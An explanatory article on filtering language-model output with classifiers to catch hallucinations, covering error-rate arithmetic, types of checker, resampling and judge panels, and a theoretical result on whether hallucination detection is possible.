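# Filtering and correcting generated text with classifiers to prevent factual errors, and the limits of doing so

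## How a classifier can stand between a language model and its reader

A language model is a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a large body of earlier text. Its writing usually reads well whether or not it is true, and researchers call the fluent but false or unsupported parts *hallucinations*. One way to deal with them is output filtering, in which a second program, a *classifier*, examines each piece of text after the model has written it, and a rule determines what happens to text the classifier judges to be wrong. The writing model is called the *generator*, and the classifier and rule together are the *filter*. Better generators have not removed the need for a filter. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which models summarise documents supplied to them. In October 2026, the latest models from Anthropic,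 Google, OpenAI and xAI had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 per cent on it, while an OpenAI model from April 2025 had a rate of 5.6 per cent.

A filter for text generated from data can compare each description with the record it describes. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) gives an example about a café called Cotto. The record lists its type as coffee shop, its food as English, its price as less than £20, its customer rating as low, its area as riverside and its nearby landmark as The Portland Arms. One description puts Cotto "at the riverside near The Portland Arms" and gets every other field right too. Another begins "Cotto is a coffee shop that serves English food in the city centre", which gets the area wrong. Crowd workers wrote both as training examples for generators, but a filter would treat the second exactly as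 it would treat a machine's mistake.

The system can do four things with the bad sentence. It can reject it, so that the reader gets no description. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) studies this option for question answering, where the system declines the questions on which an error looks most likely. The system can also choose another draft. In this procedure, called *reranking*, the generator writes several drafts, the classifier scores each, and the reader sees the one with the highest score. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (Harkous, Groves and Saffari, 2020) describes a system that moves any draft the classifier labels accurate to the top of the list and uses the generator's own probabilities to break ties. Reranking helps only if at least one of the drafts is right.

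The filter can also delete the doubtful claim. The remaining sentence says that Cotto is a coffee shop that serves English food, which agrees with the record but omits the location. Finally, the filter can rewrite the claim, replacing "city centre" with "riverside". Rewriting preserves the most information but can introduce new errors. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a method that replaces suspect names in a summary with names from the source document. When the document contained no suitable replacement, the method could insert a wrong name.

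Cleaning the training data means repairing or removing mismatched pairs like the Cotto one before training, so that the generator learns to make fewer of these mistakes. A filter leaves the generator unchanged and acts on each finished output. It can therefore work on a model that its users cannot retrain, but it adds computation every time the model writes.

### Faithful text and factual text

The second Cotto sentence is wrong according to the record, but if the café had moved since someone compiled the record, the sentence would be true and the careful description of the riverside would be false. A text is *faithful* if the source it was meant to convey supports it, and *factual* if it is true of the world, regardless of any source.

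Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a model's summary that was correct but unfaithful to its source. It placed the election for London mayor in 2016, a year the news article did not mention. They argue that such additions are acceptable when true, but in their data over 90 per cent of the details that models had brought in from outside the source articles were erroneous. A filter that removed everything unfaithful would therefore have lost little correct information from those systems' summaries. That proportion depends on the generator, though. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in the survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, describe findings in which more than half of the unsupported names and other entities were factual. The same filter would discard much correct material there.

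A classifier's job is easier when it is given a source, because it only has to compare two texts. Without one, it must detect errors using knowledge it already has or can look up. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) attributes the scarcity of research on correcting such errors in summaries to the difficulty of checking content against world knowledge, and *HalluScan* (2026) observes that detecting factual errors typically takes outside references or a search. Having a source also allows one classifier to serve many generators, because how well an answer matches its source does not depend on which model wrote it, as Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) point out in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*.

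A common way around the problem is to check claims against a trusted document as a proxy for the truth. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) does this with Wikipedia pages and reports two sources of error. A page may lack a true claim, and the checker marks some claims as unsupported when the page does support them, particularly vague claims and ones that take some reasoning to confirm.

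### Counting a filter's mistakes

An output is either correct or wrong, and a filter either accepts or rejects it, so a table with four cells covers all the possibilities. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial models as checkers, and each kept about 89 per cent of the claims that a source supported and caught about 67 per cent of the unsupported ones. Suppose a checker with these rates receives 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

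| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 801 | 99 | 900 |
| Wrong output | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| Total | 834 | 166 | 1,000 |

The *true-acceptance rate* is the share of correct outputs that the filter accepts, here 801 of 900, or 89 per cent. The *false-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 33 per cent. A *false rejection* is a correct output that the filter rejects. The filter makes 99 of these, more than the number of errors it catches. Hobbs and Hinson note that in review work each false rejection takes up an expert's time and leads people to ignore the checker.

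*Coverage* is the share of requests that still get an answer or, if the filter deletes individual claims, the share of claims it keeps. In the table, coverage is 83.4 per cent. *Released accuracy*, which Farquhar and colleagues call "rejection accuracy", is the share of released outputs that are correct. In the table, it is 801 of 834, or about 96 per cent, compared with 90 per cent without a filter. Unlike the two acceptance rates, both measures depend on how often the generator errs as well as on the checker.

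Most checkers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an output passes. A stricter threshold stops more errors but also rejects more good text, so each threshold gives a different version of the table. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-acceptance rate against the false-acceptance rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

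A classifier with a good AUROC does not necessarily filter well at the threshold in use. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) ran two checkers on the same 2,700 responses. One ranked the responses better, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.864, but had a lower F1 at the default threshold (0.763 against 0.792). F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were right.

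Another common measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true-acceptance rate and the share of wrong outputs caught. The checker in the table scores 78 per cent. Hobbs and Hinson's full system, which combines several models, averages 79.5 per cent over the eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against documents. That was higher than every average on the public leaderboard in mid-November 2026, so even the easier task of checking claims against a supplied source is far from solved.

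Papers differ in what they call a "positive". Hobbs and Hinson use the word for a supported claim, so their true-positive rate is the true-acceptance rate. Many papers on detection use it for a detected error instead, which reverses the names. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) does this, so its true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of errors caught. *C2-Faith* (2026), which tests language models as judges of reasoning, uses "false positive rate" for the share of sound examples that a judge flags, which is the false-rejection rate. Under Hobbs and Hinson's convention, the same phrase would mean the share of errors let through.

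Misunderstanding which class counts as "positive" can make a reader draw the opposite conclusion from a result. In Faujdar and Kadvani's tests on summaries, where "positive" meant hallucinated, a word-similarity measure called BERTScore had a recall of 0.991. It labelled nearly all the summaries as hallucinated, including the good ones. A reader who took "positive" to mean correct text would conclude that it kept almost every good summary.

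### The main kinds of checker

An *entailment classifier*, or natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For filtering, the first text is the source and the second is the generated output. Many of these models were trained on pairs of single sentences, but sources often run to pages. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) blamed this mismatch for earlier poor results, so they split the documents and compared them sentence by sentence. In a simple version of this method, each output sentence gets its highest score against any source sentence, and the output's overall score is the average of these. Performance also depends heavily on how much of the source the classifier sees. Faujdar and Kadvani first gave theirs only the opening 800 characters of documents with a median length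 of 3,458, and its AUROC was 0.567, barely better than guessing. Checking every output sentence against every chunk of the document raised the AUROC to 0.683 but required about twenty times as many runs of the classifier.

Other checkers learn from *synthetic errors*, which a program makes by corrupting correct text, since labelling real errors by hand is expensive. In the basic procedure, set out in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), sentences from a document and their paraphrases serve as correct examples, and changes that alter the meaning, such as a negation or a swapped name, produce the wrong ones. Harkous and colleagues adapted this to data records. They dropped a sentence to imitate an omission, repeated one, inserted one from an unrelated text, or replaced a value in the text with another value from the same record. Such a replacement could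 turn "Cotto" into "The Portland Arms" but could never produce "city centre", because no field of the record has that value. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) notes that rules like these can hardly simulate every type of error. One response is to have a strong language model write the errors, as *MiniCheck* (2024) did with GPT-4. The small checker trained on the results matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

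A general-purpose language model can also serve as the checker with no further training. The prompt contains the source, the text and a question, such as whether any part of the text lacks support. Such *prompted judges* are easy to set up, but the strongest ones add the price of a call to a large model to every check. Quality varies widely with the model. Rathmayr and colleagues put the same question to four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and got AUROCs from 0.728 down to 0.418, the lowest of which is worse than guessing. These models are small by 2026 standards. The frontier model that Hobbs and Hinson tried on a sample of claims reached a balanced accuracy of 79.6 per cent by itself, which was statistically indistinguishable from that of their full system.

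A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict whether text is wrong from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model's layers compute as it processes the text. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) finds the clearest signal in the middle and later layers of three open models. Probes usually use the generator's own activations, which takes little extra computation but is impossible when a company sells access to a model without exposing its internals. Singh and colleagues, and Rathmayr and colleagues, avoid this problem by running the finished text through a separate open model. Rathmayr and colleagues average the activations of one middle layer over the response and fit a logistic regression to the result. With this method, the four models that had done so badly as judges gave AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894,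 so their activations held information that was missing from their yes-or-no answers.

That probe learned from 15,090 human-annotated responses. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used 500 responses from the same benchmark, 400 of them for training, and all 22 of its methods, including probes, scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The difference in labelled data may explain much of the gap, but the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

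The remaining approach puts the same question to the generator several times and measures *agreement among the repeated samples*, so it needs neither a source nor labelled errors. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Their method draws ten answers and groups those that entail each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then computes the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers with one meaning give zero, and an even split between two meanings gives log 2, about 0.69. Across 30 combinations of task and model, this *semantic entropy* had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed without regard to meaning.

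The method takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, according to Rathmayr and colleagues. It also misses errors that the model repeats every time, because consistent answers look reliable, as both Farquhar and colleagues and *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) acknowledge. It is weaker still on long answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that one fabrication makes the next more likely. Follow-on fabrications were nearly four times as numerous as first ones, but their semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower.

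## What a filter with known error rates can and cannot deliver

Suppose that a generator gets a share p of its outputs right, and that a filter with true-acceptance rate t and false-acceptance rate f looks at each output once. A share tp of all outputs is then correct and accepted, and a share f(1 − p) is wrong and accepted. Coverage is the sum of the two,

s = tp + f(1 − p),

and released accuracy is tp/s.

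If t = 0.9, f = 0.3 and the generator is right 80 per cent of the time, the filter passes 72 correct outputs and 6 wrong ones out of every 100. Readers see 78 outputs, of which 7.7 per cent are wrong, down from 20 per cent without the filter. Of the 22 rejected outputs, 8 (36 per cent) were correct. The table shows results for the same filter with other generators.

| Generator's accuracy (p) | Coverage | Error rate without filter | Error rate with filter | Rejections that are false |
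|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 78% | 20% | 7.7% | 36% |
| 90% | 84% | 10% | 3.6% | 56% |
| 98% | 88.8% | 2% | 0.7% | 87.5% |

The filter is the same in every row. It multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f, here by three, so when errors are rare it cuts the error rate among accepted outputs by about two thirds. But as the generator improves, the filter has more correct text to reject by mistake and fewer errors to catch. Once p passes (1 − f)/((1 − f) + (1 − t)), which is 87.5 per cent here, most of what the filter rejects is correct. Someone who reviews only the rejections will think the filter has got worse, when in fact the generator has improved.

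The accuracy gained, tp/s − p = p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, also shrinks as p rises, from 12.3 percentage points at p = 0.80 to 1.3 points at p = 0.98. A filter with t = f discards text at random, so it gains no accuracy. The difference t − f is called Youden's index. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) derive the same dependence on it in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* for systems that keep sampling until a checker accepts.

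Whether the filter is worth using depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. If a correct answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c, the filter is worth using only if c is greater than p(1 − t)/((1 − p)(1 − f)), the ratio of correct to wrong outputs among those it rejects. For the filter above, this threshold is 0.57 at p = 0.80 and 7 at p = 0.98. The filter was plainly useful with the older generator, but with the newer one it is worth using only where an error does more than seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Errors may well be that harmful in medicine, but probably aren't in restaurant descriptions.

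At the other extreme, if a missing answer counts as a failure just as a wrong one does, a single pass can only lower the score, from p to tp. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports an example from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults for programs to repair. One model's repairs worked 32.5 per cent of the time. When a second model filtered them, with a single attempt per fault, the success rate fell to 25.1 per cent because the filter rejected working repairs.

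### The error rates move with the generator

The rates t and f are averages over the text the filter receives, so they can change with a new generator, although the discussion above treats them as properties of the filter. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs from 17 models passed the basic tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using a much more extensive set of tests to determine which programs were wrong. The false-acceptance rate closely tracked the models' ability, rising from 1.5 per cent for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that stronger models make subtler mistakes.

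This is compatible with an earlier study of the same benchmark, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which found that weaker models produce more false positives. Both trends can hold because Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that are accepted, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If the tests never reject a correct program and a generator is right 10 per cent of the time, with f = 0.015, then 12 per cent of its accepted programs would be wrong. For a generator that is right 90 per cent of the time, with f = 0.31, the figure would be only 3 per cent.

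Resetting the threshold is a partial remedy for filters that produce a score, but not for a set of pass-or-fail tests, which has no threshold. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model under 19 *reward models*, which are models trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 let through more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would give. An operator should therefore measure t and f again, and reset the threshold, whenever the generator changes.

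*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) points out that a checker that is always right about one requirement can score worse in an audit only because the generator's remaining failures are of other kinds. Suppose a filter catches every wrong location in a café description and nothing else. If half of all errors are wrong locations, the filter catches half of all errors. After an update teaches the generator to get locations right, the filter catches none of the remaining errors, though it still judges locations perfectly.

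### Long texts

Small error rates per claim become large error rates per text when a text makes many claims. A description of a café might make five, and an encyclopaedic answer might make dozens. If a filter wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct claims, and the flags are independent, a text of 20 correct claims has a 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, chance of passing without a flag. The other 64 per cent of such texts receive at least one false alarm. For 90 per cent of them to pass without a flag, the filter would need a false-rejection rate of about 0.5 per cent per claim, a tenth of the original rate.

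The results depend heavily on what the system does with flagged claims. Suppose each claim is correct with probability 0.98 and the filter accepts 30 per cent of wrong claims. Without filtering, 67 per cent of 20-claim texts are free of errors. If the system withholds every text that has a flag, 88 per cent of the released texts are free of errors, but it releases only 27 per cent of all texts. If it deletes the flagged claims instead, it can release every text, and about 89 per cent are free of errors, but the average text loses one correct claim. With these numbers, deletion is much better, provided that the text still makes sense without the deleted claims.

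The 64 per cent figure assumes that false alarms are independent, but real ones probably cluster. For instance, an oddly phrased source document may cause a checker to flag several claims in one text and none in another. Clustering reduces the number of texts affected. If a text's claims were always either all flagged or all accepted, only 5 per cent of correct texts would be affected, but each of those would lose all its claims.

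### Drawing drafts until one passes

Rejecting an output need not leave the reader with nothing, because the system can ask the generator for another draft. Suppose it draws up to N drafts and releases the first that the filter accepts. Each draft passes with probability s, so the chance that at least one of the N passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whichever draft it is, the chance that an accepted draft is correct is tp/s. Multiplying the two gives the probability of releasing a correct answer:

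S(N) = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar proves this formula for a system that draws all N drafts and picks one of the accepted ones at random, which is equivalent. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first does not change, so drawing more drafts cannot raise the success rate above tp/s.

With p = 0.5, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, s is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.45/0.55, or 82 per cent.

| Drafts (N) | At least one draft is correct | Correct answer released | Wrong answer released | No answer |
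|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 75% | 65% | 14.5% | 20% |
| 5 | 97% | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |

Candidate availability, in the second column, keeps rising towards 100 per cent, but after five drafts the reader receives hardly any more correct answers. Released accuracy is 82 per cent in every row, so under these assumptions resampling improves coverage but does not change the reliability of a released answer.

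A stricter threshold raises the ceiling but requires more drafts. Mukherjee and colleagues show that a system which samples until a draft passes needs 1/s drafts on average, which is 1.8 here. A stricter setting with t = 0.5 and f = 0.05 would raise the ceiling to 91 per cent and the average to 3.6 drafts. Statistical calibration can set such a threshold to keep errors below a stated limit, but no threshold helps when wrong drafts score as highly as right ones.

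### Requests differ in difficulty

The formula holds for a single request, with its own p, t and f, and can give badly wrong results if these are averages over many requests. The 2024 model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96 per cent of them. Iyengar calculates the actual figure as 61 per cent, using the success rate on each problem, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

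Stroebl and colleagues model a generator that redrafts a program each time tests reject it, on tasks that are either easy or hard. With values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58 per cent of tasks are easy and the generator solves them with probability 0.87, while it solves the hard ones with probability 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first draft, about 16 per cent of accepted programs are wrong. Most easy tasks pass at once, so a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. After one rejection, the probability that it is hard rises from 42 to 83 per cent. The share of accepted programs that are wrong therefore rises to 42 per cent on the second draft and 58 per cent on the third.

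So the third attempt is more likely to release a wrong program than a correct one. If an error does as much harm as a correct program does good, the system should stop after two drafts, even when drafts cost nothing. In experiments on HumanEval with 200 programs per task, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. When an error did four times as much harm as a success did good, it was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. They also conclude that no number of retries will let a cheap, weak model catch up with a strong one if the strong model is right on its first try more often than the weak model's accepted answers are right.

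The largest measured gap between how often a model produces a correct draft and how often that draft is chosen comes from math problems with no external check on the answers. *Large Language Monkeys*, the 2024 study that released the samples Iyengar uses, generated up to 10,000 answers to each MATH problem.

Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98 per cent of those problems, but its most common answer was correct only about 43 per cent of the time. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had already found that majority voting and selection by a reward model both level off before 100 samples.

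### Releasing the draft with the highest score

With reranking, the ceiling on the success rate is the share of correct drafts among those with the highest scores, a narrower quantity than t and f. The success rate approaches this share as the number of drafts grows, because the selected draft then almost always comes from the very top of the score range.

That share can be higher or lower than tp/s. With p = 0.5, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 as before, the accepted drafts might fall into a middle band and a top band. If the top band holds 40 per cent of all correct drafts and 2 per cent of all wrong ones, the success rate climbs towards 95 per cent as the number of drafts grows. If it holds 10 per cent of each, because the checker gives some wrong drafts top scores, the success rate peaks at 72 per cent with four drafts, falls to 55 per cent with twenty, and approaches 50 per cent, no better than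 a single unfiltered draft. The acceptance rates are identical in the two cases, so an operator cannot use them to determine which one applies.

Iyengar found examples of both. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, releasing the draft with the highest combined score from several checkers succeeded 86 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for accept-or-reject filtering by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same scoring method succeeded about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 per cent for a single call to a judge.

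### Asking several judges

A majority vote of several unreliable judges can be more accurate than a single judge. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows, provided that each judge is right more often than not and the judges err independently. Language models do not err independently, and a majority vote amplifies whatever judgment most of them share about a particular answer, even if it is wrong.

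T₁ and F₁ are the true- and false-acceptance rates of one judge, and Tₖ and Fₖ are those of a majority vote of k judges. Iyengar shows that majority voting lowers the accuracy ceiling exactly when Fₖ/F₁ is greater than Tₖ/T₁, meaning that voting multiplies the false-acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true-acceptance rate. In one worked example, 60 per cent of wrong answers look convincing, and each judge accepts these with probability 0.75 and other wrong answers with probability 0.05. A single judge therefore accepts 47 per cent of wrong answers, while a very large panel accepts all the convincing ones, or 60 per cent. If every judge accepts the same 90 per cent of correct answers, voting leaves the true-acceptance rate unchanged. With p = 0.4, the ceiling then falls from 56 to 50 per cent.

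A rise in false acceptances does not by itself do harm. If each judge in the example instead accepted any correct answer with probability 0.6, a large panel would accept all of them, and the ceiling would rise from 46 to 53 per cent even though more wrong answers would get through.

With real judges, repeated calls sometimes improve the success rate and sometimes barely change it. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. Going from one judge call to nine multiplied false acceptances by 1.052 and true acceptances by 1.026, so the success rate barely changed. On GPQA, the same increase in calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of drafts. A forecast based on the judges' average error rates predicted gains two to three times as large because it did not account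 for how the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty.

The evidence closest to a faithfulness filter comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The study converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. On a second dataset the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, though an operator needs labelled examples to find out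 which judge is best.

Agreement still carries some information. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of them, compared with 63.1 per cent of the others. A filter that released only unanimous verdicts would have had 32 per cent coverage and a 9.1 per cent error rate. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 0.02 per cent. One reservation is that Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the truth, and many of the items are ambiguous. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

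Newer models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open models to form a panel of eleven raised this to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was slightly less accurate, at 91.5 per cent against 93.3 per cent, so the added diversity did not make up for the weaker judges.

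More complex ways of counting votes have helped little. Kohli found that the stable alternatives to a simple majority closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting. Hossain and colleagues designed two rules that discount votes from judges with shared weaknesses. On eight datasets about factual support, neither rule was more precise than a simple majority.

### From mathematics and code to factual claims

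Most of these measurements concern mathematics and programming, where researchers can easily check which answers are right. The algebra applies to any subject, but the error rates and the dependence between drafts and verdicts vary.

The resampling formula assumes that, for a given request, the drafts are independent and so are the filter's verdicts on them. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on answers that a model wrote to the same prompt during training, though some of this may come from differences in difficulty between prompts. Correlated errors do harm when they concentrate on the requests that the generator usually gets wrong, but they do not always do harm. If a filter accepts every wrong draft on a fifth of requests and none on the rest, and p is 0.5 throughout, the average ceiling is 89 per cent rather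 than 82.

Factual questions are likely to be of that kind, since a model that never learned a fact will not find it by trying again. Suppose a generator always answers half of the questions correctly and the other half wrongly, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2 as before. With one draft, 45 per cent of questions are answered correctly, 10 per cent are answered wrongly and 45 per cent are unanswered, as in the earlier table. With five drafts, 50 per cent are correct and 34 per cent wrong, so released accuracy drops from 82 to 60 per cent. With ten drafts it is 53 per cent. Each retry on a question the generator cannot answer gives a false statement another chance to pass the filter. If the wrong drafts all repeat one false statement, and the filter always gives the same verdict on it, retries have no effect on that question.

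Taking a vote among the drafts does not solve the problem. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested polling methods on five benchmarks where answers could not be easily verified. Polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy, even with 25 times the compute of a single sample.

An outside source of information helps more than additional opinions do. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found that small models struggle as checkers when the check requires memorised facts, so they let the models first consult a tool, such as a calculator or a document retriever. The same reasoning favours filters that compare a text with a supplied record. A generator that is given the record and writes "city centre" in one draft may well write "riverside" in the next, so p is less likely to be zero for any particular request, and a second draft has a real chance of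 being right.

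## Whether a classifier can learn to recognise false statements at all

The calculations above took the filter's error rates as given. Whether a program can learn to tell true statements from false ones at all depends on the examples it learns from. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that detection is impossible for most collections of possible truths if the program sees only correct statements, but always possible eventually if it also sees errors labelled as such.

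### The detection theorem

The proof treats detection as a game between a detector and an adversary. Both have a list of candidate sets, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. Each set contains the statements that would be true if the world were a certain way. The adversary secretly picks one of them, K, as the truth, and also picks a set G of everything the language model can output. The adversary then shows the detector the members of K one at a time, in any order, so that every member eventually appears. After each example, the detector may check whether particular statements belong to G or to any candidate set. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that G contains something outside K. The detector succeeds if, from some finite number of examples onward, every guess is right. It has unlimited computing power and does not have to identify when it has reached that point.

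Suppose the statements are the whole numbers from 1 up, either all of them are true or all but one are, and the model can output every number. The adversary shows 2, 3, 4 and so on, holding back 1. The detector must eventually report an error, because 1 would be false if the adversary never showed it. The adversary then shows 1 and holds back the smallest number not yet shown, until the detector reports an error again. If this cycle never ends, every number appears, so the model never erred and the detector was wrong infinitely often. If the detector stops reporting errors for good, the adversary never shows the missing number, and the detector has missed a real error.

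The detector fails because correct examples can never rule out a set that is too large. If the correct set is "all numbers except 7", for example, every correct example also belongs to "all numbers". Allowing more guesses does not always help. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes a similar strategy that defeats learners even when they can name two candidates at once.

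Karbasi and colleagues show that detection is possible for exactly those collections of candidate sets in which a learner could identify K, the set of true statements, from correct examples. E. Mark Gold posed this identification problem in 1967. A learner that can identify K can detect false statements by checking more and more of the model's outputs against it. Conversely, a working detector can be used to identify K. The learner takes a list of the candidates, drops each one that lacks a statement already shown, and runs the detector on the others as if each were a model's output. The first step eventually removes every candidate that lacks a true statement, and the second removes those that contain all the true statements and some false ones, so the first candidate left is K.

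Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification is possible exactly when every candidate set has a finite "tell-tale" subset that no smaller candidate within that set contains. The set of all numbers has none, because any finite group of numbers also fits inside a candidate that lacks some other number. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that even the collection of all regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, fails this test. Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector exists for their example, in which each set holds the multiples of one number, but the example passes the test because each set's smallest member identifies that set.

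In the second version of the game, the adversary must show every statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector now reports an error only if the model can output one of the statements labelled false so far. It never raises a false alarm, and it eventually catches any model that errs, because every false statement appears at some point. This works for any list of candidates, but the detector does not generalise. It only checks whether the model can output a known error, so the proof gives no reason to expect that a classifier trained on some errors will recognise others.

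### Whether synthetic errors are enough

Synthetic errors meet the theorem's conditions only if the program that makes them eventually produces every false statement and labels each one correctly. The value swaps described earlier fail the first condition, because they could never place Cotto in the city centre. Generating more errors does not make up for the missing ones. If every synthetic error in the number game is 0, which belongs to none of the candidate sets, the detector receives endless correctly labelled errors, but the adversary still defeats it exactly as before.

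Labels can also be wrong, because a corrupted sentence sometimes happens to be true. If the model can output even one true statement that was labelled false, the detector in the proof will report an error forever. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy labels as an open problem. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner's tolerance for bad data can depend on the form of the examples. In a world where exactly one statement is false, a learner shown supposedly correct examples fails if even one of them may be wrong, while a learner shown pairs, each with one true and one false statement in unknown order, can tolerate any finite number of bad pairs, because every good pair contains the same false statement. Pairs have this advantage only for certain collections, and with clean data a learner can identify fewer collections from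 pairs than from correct examples.

Classifiers trained on synthetic errors can learn to detect real ones, but they may also learn to detect features unrelated to truth. The detector in *HalluPeer* (2026) was trained only on errors that a language model had inserted into peer reviews. It caught all 20 genuine errors that annotators found in 1,161 reviews from another conference, but it also flagged 22.1 per cent of the sound reviews, so only about one flag in 14 was correct. *Lost in Speech* (2026) reports a detector that flagged 35 per cent of truthful articles written by people. It flagged all of these articles after a rewrite that changed their style but preserved every fact. It had partly learned to recognise machine-written text, and an output filter receives only such text. A second detector trained the same way flagged 59 per cent of the rewritten articles, so the problem varies with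 the model.

Training on better synthetic errors helps a classifier recognise false statements. In *Teaching with Lies* (2025), using vetted errors of increasing difficulty instead of random ones raised a small detector's F1 on a medical benchmark from 0.528 to 0.664.

### What success in the limit leaves out

The theorem is about judging a whole model, whereas a filter judges one statement at a time. For single statements, a trivial rule succeeds in the limit, even without labelled errors. The filter rejects a statement until it appears among the correct examples, then accepts it. It eventually accepts every true statement and never accepts a false one. At any given moment, though, it rejects every true statement it has not yet seen, so its coverage could be close to zero.

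The theorem's standard is also much stricter than a filter needs. The model in the number game makes at most one error among infinitely many outputs, so a detector asked only whether more than 1 per cent of outputs were wrong could answer "no" every time and be right. Karbasi and colleagues list this relaxed kind of detection as an open problem. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, bring error rates into the theory, but for generators rather than detectors. For every error rate above zero, again measured as a long-run limit, they construct a collection that a generator can learn to produce with errors at that rate and no lower.

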